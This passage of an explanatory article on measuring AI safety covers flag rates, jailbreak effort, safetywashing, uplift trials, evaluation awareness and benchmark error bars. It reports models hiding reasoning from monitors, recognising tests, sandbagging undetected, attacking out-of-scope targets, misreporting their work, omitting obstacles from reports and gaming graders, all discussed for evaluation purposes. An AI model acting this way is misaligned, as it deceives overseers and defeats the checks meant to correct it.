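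Flag counts also leave out any misbehaviour that the monitor misses. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Suppose both models misbehaved equally often, but the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases and 45% of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags without being any safer. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so missed cases probably don't fully explain its lower flag count. Still, anyone who uses flags as an indicator should also ask for the monitor's detection rate.

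**Safeguard effort** measures how hard it is to deliberately make a model misbehave. AISI records how many hours its experts need to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. This suits deliberate attacks better than an average failure rate does, and it doesn't saturate because hours have no fixed maximum. More hours mean that the safeguards are harder to break, but don't guarantee that they will hold. The number depends on who the experts are and what tools they have, and it covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak. If an expert spends 40 hours finding one and then publishes it, everyone else can use it within a few minutes.

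A **dangerous-capability threshold** marks the point at which a model could do serious harm, as in the developers' frameworks described earlier. In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. The tests included diagnosing failures in real research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. Bad behaviour would matter more in a model that has crossed the threshold, so the developer needs stronger evidence from the other indicators, although crossing it doesn't mean that the model behaves badly.

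**Company practice** covers what a developer does around its models, such as whether it tests them before release and protects employees who report problems. The best-known measure is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The institute gathers evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in several areas, which the institute combines into an overall grade. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company earned more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed humans.

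Google DeepMind objected that the index did not capture all of its safety work. Any index based largely on public documents has this problem, since a company's score depends on what it discloses as well as what it does. The institute also has its own policy goals, which may influence the questions it asks, and it has changed the questions and the panel between editions. A company's move from a C to a C+ is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The index is more useful for finding specific gaps, such as the lack of a published safety framework.

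### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many safety benchmarks are flawed because a developer can raise the score by making the model more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this flaw was. They started with language models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. For the 26 models tuned for chat, this combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score.

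They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores always mean safer in this table of some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
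|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
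| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA followed general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically followed another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They called the result safetywashing, because a developer can train a larger model and present the higher scores as safety progress.

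Their clearest example is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model has confidence *c* in its answers and is right a fraction *a* of the time, the Brier score comes to

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the left-hand term of the Brier score measures calibration. The other term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence. Its score is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, which looks much better even though its calibration is worse. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the calibration term had a correlation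 of 20.1%.

Users still benefit when a new model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the change, and a company deciding whether to deploy it for medical questions mainly needs to know how often it is wrong. But a higher safety score can't show that the developer's safety work helped, because a developer with no safety team might have made the same gain by training a larger model. It also can't show that total risk fell, because the growth in capability that raises TruthfulQA scores also gives models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, as the WMDP results show.

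To isolate the effect of safety work, an evaluator can compare the same model with and without a safety technique, or estimate the score a model of that capability would normally get. If a company's truthfulness score rises from 70% to 85%, and models with the same gain in capability usually reach 83%, the safety work can account for only about two points. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons voluntarily, because other fields adopted similar rules and then gradually stopped following them. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

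The study is a limited guide to current models. It tested models ranging from very small ones to the best open models of early 2024, and a correlation across such a wide range may be much weaker among frontier models, which are all highly capable. The estimates are also rough because the study covered only 26 models. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33.2%, which counts as low, has a 95% confidence interval of about −6% to 64%. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

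Results from 2026 show why the correlations need regular updates. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that Astra is both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to jailbreak, and it credits new training methods. In AISI's tests, however, unauthorised attacks became more frequent with each of the three models. So as capability increases, some safety properties can improve while others get worse, and a new training method can reverse the relationship for one of them.

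The name of a safety measure can mislead, because a word like "alignment" can refer to different behaviours. The blogger Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and kept personal data private. He still considers the model "pretty misaligned" because it often does what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. His judgement is informal, but it concerns a different behaviour from the one GDPx measured.

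### Ruling a danger out

Saturation is especially damaging to threshold indicators. As with METR's coding tests, a low score on an easy test can rule out a danger, but a high score can't show that the danger exists.

Failing an easy capability test can change the estimate of a model's risk much more than passing it does. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time while harmless ones pass it 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%. Now suppose that models improve until 99% of the harmless ones pass. Passing then leaves the chance at 10%, and almost no model fails, so the test no longer provides evidence that a model is safe.

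Some of the tests developers rely on have already saturated. Anthropic used to rule out one dangerous level of capability by showing that its models did badly on tests of AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in early 2026, so Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a small survey of a company's employees than a test the model failed.

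Harder tests would restore the missing evidence for a while, but they would be increasingly expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wants two people to attempt each task for comparison. That comes to 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. By the time the tasks are ready, a frontier model may be able to do most of them. If this continues, developers will have fewer tests that their newest models reliably fail.

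The argument is persuasive about fixed benchmarks, but it conflates two situations. A model may pass a test for dangerous capabilities because it is harmless and the test is too easy, in which case a harder test would help, or because it is dangerous, in which case a harder test would only delay the discovery. A developer who keeps commissioning harder tests until the model fails one can always report a reassuring result. The developer can prevent this by writing down in advance which result will be decisive, as with capability indicators.

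### Whether human trials can fill the gap

One response to benchmark saturation is to measure what people can do with a model instead of what the model knows. In a randomised trial, some participants get the model and others don't, and the difference in their performance is called uplift. A trial can remain informative long after models have saturated the written tests, because people still find laboratory work hard. It can also support a conclusion in either direction, since a large difference would be direct evidence of danger.

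*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

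In the group with AI, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The models did well on biology benchmarks at the time, so the result is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't establish a practical danger. Participants with AI struggled most with cloning DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

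The trial is much weaker as evidence that the models gave no help. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the result is compatible with AI raising it to about 17%. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 300 people per group, about four times as many as this one had.

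Intermediate steps gave more information than the final outcome. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues describe the likely benefit as modest. Anyone designing a similar trial should count intermediate steps from the start, because when few participants finish, the final outcome captures little of what they did.

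The trial could understate the danger. Most participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined person might use the models better and work for longer than eight weeks. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the laboratory was already equipped and the tasks were simpler than the real work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

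The bigger obstacle to replacing benchmarks with trials is that trials are slow. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, so the results mostly concern older models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then developers had released stronger models, about which the trial provided little evidence. A trial takes too long to determine whether next month's model is safe to release, but it can show whether benchmark scores tend to exaggerate the danger, which helps developers interpret later models' scores.

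### Models that recognise tests

Benchmarks and behaviour rates can also be unreliable because a model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages from the company's safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The effect on a measured rate is simple to work out. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *r* its failure rate when it recognises a test, and *u* its failure rate otherwise. The evaluator measures

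*m* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and its failure rate in real use is 1%. If it recognises 20% of tests, the evaluator measures a failure rate of 0.8%. If a later model has the same failure rate in real use but recognises 60% of tests, the evaluator measures 0.4%. The published rate has halved, but the model is no safer. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model had no failures in 300 trials but recognised half of them, only the other 150 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

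Recognizing a test can also raise a measured rate, because a model that believes an exercise is simulated may attack a target, thinking nobody can get hurt. AISI noted that this might have affected Astra's 29.2%, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. In some runs, Astra attacked after an explicit warning that anything not listed was out of bounds. This is a reasonable way to score instruction-following, but it doesn't show how often Astra would attack a target it believed to be real. That rate could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

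For threshold indicators, the danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect the underperformance. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the finding weakens the one conclusion that easy tests used to support, because a low score rules out a danger only if the model performed as well as it could.

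GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's biology tests for the High level, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. But the two sets of tests may have measured different skills, and small declines can happen by chance. An evaluator could investigate by training the model briefly on similar tasks, which tends to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. A large jump in its score would suggest that the original score understated the model's ability.

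Tests that replay real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests, which is one reason to prefer OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks to a small set of invented scenarios. A developer should also publish an estimate of how often the model recognised each test. If that share differs between two models, some of the difference in their failure rates may be due to test recognition.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

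Despite these problems, safety results can change what a company does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

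Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was also less likely than before to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within the user's limits. A single score that combined usefulness and safety might have gone up despite the decline in safety. OpenAI could act on that decline only because it measured the behaviours separately. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of holding back a release to meet its safety standards.

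Outsiders can't check how close the decision was. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after a summer of security incidents, so the test results may not have been the only reason for its decision. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard changed.

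## Telling a real difference from noise, and recognising saturation

A model can score a point or two above or below any pass mark by luck, so even a published mark would not have settled whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Comparing two scores requires an estimate of how much they vary by chance, and the same estimate helps to identify a saturated benchmark.

### The error in one score

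Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The model's score on the sample is an estimate of what it would score on the whole collection, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of the miss. If a model scores *s* on *n* independent items, each marked right or wrong, then

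SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

A model that scores 90% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so in this case it runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. On the 41 problems that Epoch AI scores in FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 90% has a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval about 18 points wide. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

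The funder who set a target of 90% on Tier 4 would have seen the same model miss it in June 2026 and meet it in September because of one more correct answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 88% in June, which fits 36 correct answers out of 41. By September, the model's reported score was 90.2%, or 37 correct answers.

Part of the error comes from the choice of items, and the rest comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The size of each part can be estimated from the two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems. Epoch AI counts eight problems solved in at least one of the runs, so four were solved in both and four in only one. That implies a run-to-run error of about 3 points. The formula gives a total error of 4.8 points, which leaves just under 4 for the choice of problems,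 because independent errors add as squares. These figures are rough, since they come from only two runs, which also used different harnesses.

The part of the standard error that matters depends on the claim. Running the model several times is enough to test whether it can solve these particular problems, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty to that claim. A claim about how good the model is at research mathematics needs the full standard error, and even that may be too small, because Epoch AI did not draw its problems at random from all of mathematics.

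The formula also fails when items come in groups. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, made up of 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in French will often fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results from Anthropic models, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 3.05 times as large. Evaluators should therefore report the number of groups as well as the number of items.

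Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to get rid of run-to-run variation. At zero temperature, a true-or-false question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. Repeated runs then give the same answers, but scores differ more from item to item, which in Miller's example triples the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. It is better to keep the normal temperature and average several answers to each item.

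### The error in a difference

If two models answer separate sets of items, their errors combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

For models that score 90% and 92% on 500 items each, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the 2-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors. A gap needs to be at least 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test.

Most benchmarks give every model the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item, so items that both models get right or both get wrong contribute nothing. If the models disagree on a share *d* of the items and the gap between their scores is *δ*, then

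SE of the difference = √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*).

If the two models' results differ on 6% of 500 items, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The same 2-point gap is then 1.8 standard errors, which still isn't enough to distinguish it from noise. This gain in precision requires only the results on each item, but developers often don't publish them.

On a very small test, it is easier to count the disagreements, meaning the problems that only one of the two models solved. GPT-6 Astra missed one Tier 4 problem of 41 and Claude Fable 5 missed four. If Astra solved everything that Fable solved, they disagreed on three problems, all in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and three tosses land the same way a quarter of the time. For that probability to drop below 5%, one model would need to solve six problems that the other missed, with none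 the other way round, which is a gap of about 15 percentage points on this test.

The formulas are unreliable with so few items. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 original Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 that it did not have. Under the formula for separate items, this gap is 2.2 standard errors, which would pass the 95% test. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a probability of about 7% that a result at least this unlikely would occur by chance. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the difference is not significant.

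Two models can differ by more than noise even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often treat overlap as a tie. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives ratings for late November of 1,527 ± 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,520 ± 5 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1,512 ± 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the margin of error on the gap between Carbon and Neon is √(10² + 8²), or about 13. The gap is 15, which exceeds that margin although the intervals overlap. Carbon's lead of 7 over Argon is within that pair's margin of about 11, so it may be noise. A real difference can also be too small to matter. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

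Counting wins across benchmarks can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads its rival by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 items and trails by about 3 points on two other tests, one of which has only 164 items. The rival wins more tests, but only the first model's lead in mathematics is statistically significant, so the limited evidence favours the first model.

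### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can use these formulas to decide in advance whether a test is worth running. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *δ*, while limiting false alarms to 5%, the test needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²

items, where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single item.

If two models with true scores of 89% and 91% answer separate items, *V* is 0.89 × 0.11 + 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.18, and each model needs about 3,500 items. If they answer the same items and disagree on 6% of them, with the better model alone right on 4% and the weaker one alone right on 2%, *V* falls to 0.06 − 0.02², or about 0.06, and about 1,170 items are enough. The saving shrinks as the models disagree on more items. If they disagreed on 12%, they would need about 2,350 items.

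In his own example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is realistic for multiple-choice questions but not for problems like those in Tier 4, which each take a mathematician weeks to write. At three weeks each, 1,170 problems would take about 70 years of specialist work.

Asking the model each question several times costs less than adding questions. For a test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each extra answer helps less than the last, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance that comes from which questions are in the test. In his worked example, two answers per question remove a third of the variance in a score, four remove half, and no number removes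 more than two thirds.

A small expert benchmark can still measure large changes well. Tier 4 scores rose from 5% to 97.6%, which is clearly a real improvement even without a significance test. But it is a mistake to use the same 41 problems to decide which of this month's two best models is ahead.

### Why points mislead near the ceiling

A common way to model the S-shaped link between ability and score is the logistic curve, in which a model of ability *θ* scores

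*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)).

Ability on this curve is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At 50% the log-odds are 0, and a gain of one unit raises the score by 23 points, to 73%. At 95% the log-odds are 2.94, and the same gain raises the score by only 3 points, to 98%. The two gains are equal by this measure, but someone who looked only at points would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

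Random error also shrinks near the ceiling, but the gap between models' scores shrinks faster. If two models answer separate items, detecting a rise from 50% to 73% takes about 66 items per model, while a rise from 95% to 98% takes about 540. A test that was large enough to separate one generation of models may therefore be too small to separate the next, even if the improvement is just as large.

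When scores are high, error rates show progress more clearly than the scores do. A model that goes from 95% to 98% has removed about three fifths of its mistakes, and a company that has to correct those mistakes would notice. A KPI for a test in this range could reasonably be "halve the error rate" instead of "gain three points".

Log-odds have their own problems. The simple curve assumes that all items are equally hard. It also exaggerates small differences near the top of the scale. Going from 39 to 40 correct answers out of 41 adds 0.7 units of log-odds, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds, though it doesn't imply infinite ability. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which isn't true if the test has faulty items.

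### Faulty items and the real ceiling

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, investigated this for MMLU, the broad knowledge test on which OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8%. Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the test's 57 subjects, and traced them to their original source where they could. They judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one answer was right, and whether the answer key gave that answer. Some faults came from careless copying, such as an option split in two. Others came from missing context, such as a question about "equation 16" that didn't include the equation.

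More than 9% of the questions they checked were faulty. After weighting the subjects by size, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. A model that reasons correctly but misses every faulty item could score at most 93.5%. It will match some of the wrong keys by luck, though. If it does so a quarter of the time, as with random guesses among four options, the ceiling rises to about 95%. So o1 had perhaps 2 or 3 points left to gain, rather than the 8 between its score and 100%.

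Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. The ten models compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on those without faults. The original scores therefore made it look as if these models knew little virology.

The effect on rankings is less certain. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th of more than 50 models on all the questions, and joint first of ten on the sound ones. Among those ten, it had ranked eighth on all the questions. The ten models' scores on the 43 sound questions correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, so three questions separate first place from last. Gema and colleagues see the changes in rank as evidence that faulty questions distort comparisons. Faulty questions may well do so, but differences in score this small could easily be luck.

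The experts also sometimes disagreed about whether a question was faulty. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to a perfect 1.0 in formal logic. A ceiling based on such an audit is therefore an estimate with its own error.

FrontierMath shows that benchmarks written by experts can still contain many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the total rose to 42%, with Epoch AI correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12.

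The audit also changes the meaning of an older result that looked like a limit on what models could do. Epoch AI had once estimated that all its runs of all models combined would probably never solve more than 70% of FrontierMath. As a check, it gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems the model had not solved, and all of them failed. If faulty problems were at least as common among the unsolved ones as in the whole set, about four or more of those ten had an error, and some may have been impossible to get right.

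Digital Applied reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Part of that increase comes from the correction, and an evaluator could find out how much by running the same model on both versions. Anyone whose KPI depends on a benchmark should ask for that comparison whenever the benchmark's owner corrects its items.

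### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and Reuel count a benchmark as saturated only if its top scores are both near the ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. They call it stagnated if the top scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. The distinction matters because a stagnated benchmark can recover when better models appear. Their example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models clustered at low scores until a breakthrough in model design separated them again.

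The definition does not use human performance, because reliable human scores are often unavailable and models above the human level can still differ from one another.

To measure how far a benchmark has gone, Akhtar and Reuel take the scores of the best model, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and a value of at least 0.9 as very high. Unusually, the standard error uses the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. This is meant to keep size alone from deciding the result, since the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand.

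This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92% on a test of 500 items. Using the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the number of items in the formula gives a standard error of 7.4 points, an *R* of 0.41 and an *S* of 0.85, which counts as high saturation. Using all 500 items gives a standard error of 1.6 points, an *R* of 1.93 and an *S* of 0.02, which counts as low. However, a gap of 1.93 standard errors is just short of significance at the 95% level, so the models are statistically indistinguishable in both cases.

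The index can also err in the other direction. Scores of 95% and 91% on the same test give an *S* of 0.76, which is in the index's highly saturated range. But the gap is about 2.5 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

There is a case for some adjustment, because the first and fifth of five models will be some distance apart even if all five are equally good. If five equal models answered separate sets of items, luck alone would put the best and worst about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.07 with the full number of items. Without an adjustment, a completely uninformative benchmark would therefore be rated as barely saturated. Using the square root of the number of items avoids this, but it inflates the standard error by a factor that depends on the size of the test, about 5 for 500 items and 10 for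 10,000, and those particular factors have no basis in sampling theory.

A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't measure how close models are to the ceiling. Akhtar and Reuel use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always counted as having reached it. LiveBench, a test whose owners regularly replace its questions, has an *S* of 0.99 although its top scores are only around 79%. Akhtar and Reuel describe this as stagnation but still include LiveBench in their total of saturated benchmarks.

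Someone judging a single benchmark can do so more accurately with the results on each item. A paired comparison of these results shows whether the top models differ. An expert can locate the ceiling by reading the items that all of those models miss. If 60 of 80 such items are faulty, the models have nearly reached the ceiling. If all 80 are sound, the models have stagnated, and better ones could still score higher. A group of models scoring 58% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 would have seemed stagnant, although they had almost reached the ceiling.

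### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and Reuel applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from model developers' reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. They then looked for features that distinguish the saturated benchmarks from the rest.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with the share rising from 42.9% among those released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the features. Akhtar and Reuel suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for tests they see repeatedly. That is plausible, but models also become more capable over the same years, and a study of this kind cannot separate the two explanations.

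The other consistent predictor was the number of items, with larger tests less saturated. This result is partly built into the formula. For models scoring 95% and 92%, *S* falls from 0.85 on 500 items to 0.72 on 2,000 and 0.59 on 5,000, although the gap between the scores is the same. The advice to use larger tests is still sound because they can detect smaller differences, but that follows from how standard errors are calculated and doesn't depend on any data.

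Several benchmark features that people expect to protect against saturation had no detectable effect. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices. Keeping test data private made no measurable difference either, and Akhtar and Reuel conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. Tests in several languages seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

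The evidence for that last conclusion is very thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, four benchmarks chosen at random from the 60 would give the same result 6.5% of the time. A simple count therefore could not have shown a significant benefit from private data, however large the real benefit was. Tier 4 seems to have become saturated mostly without contamination, so secrecy probably doesn't stop saturation, but the study neither confirms this nor shows that private data is useless against contamination.

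Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of a similar age. ARC-AGI, one of the examples, was still unsaturated in the study's data but has since become saturated.

The total of 29 also depends heavily on the settings. When Akhtar and Reuel used the full number of items instead of its square root, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 across the settings they tried. So the study is fairly good evidence that MATH-500 (*S* = 0.92), a set of 500 competition problems, is more saturated than TruthfulQA (*S* = 0.55), but weak evidence that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

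Public leaderboards add some uncertainty too, because many omit new models. The paper also lists 564 items for GPQA Diamond in one example row, but this graduate-level science test has 198. With the correct number, *S* would rise from about 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the high category.

Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented problems such as contamination or wrong answers. These benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case, because it creates false confidence that models have the ability being tested. They point out that regulators are especially at risk, since benchmarks listed in a rule may become outdated faster than the rule can be updated.

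### From launch to later scores

The history of individual benchmarks shows more concretely how long a test lasts. In the table below, the GPQA Diamond scores come from Akhtar and Reuel. They don't give the top score for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, but the 11.4-point gap they report and its standard error imply that it is either 38% or 74%. Only the lower score is credible for a 2025 model.

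The ARC-AGI figures come from several sources. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 score on the newest version, in which a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment. ARC Prize had put the best score at that version's launch at about 0.5%, and it has verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the winning scores in an annual competition. Entries must run offline, so they are not the large commercial models in the other rows.

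| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | Later score | Time from launch | Did the test set change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 91.8% (o1, 2024) | About 4 years | No |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) | Under 2 years | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | About 38% (late 2025) | Under 1 year | Yes, from 3,000 to 2,500 items |
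| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | Yes, 12 problems corrected and 7 removed |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | Over 6 years | Yes, later scores use a set from 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24.0% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, December 2026) | 21 months | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under 6 months | No, but the harness matters greatly |

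The GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam results are about a year old, so they show how fast scores on those tests changed at first, not where they stand in December 2026. The newest ARC-AGI-3 result is the 100% that Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. That result used an adapter for the model's provider, so it isn't comparable with the 62.7% in the table.

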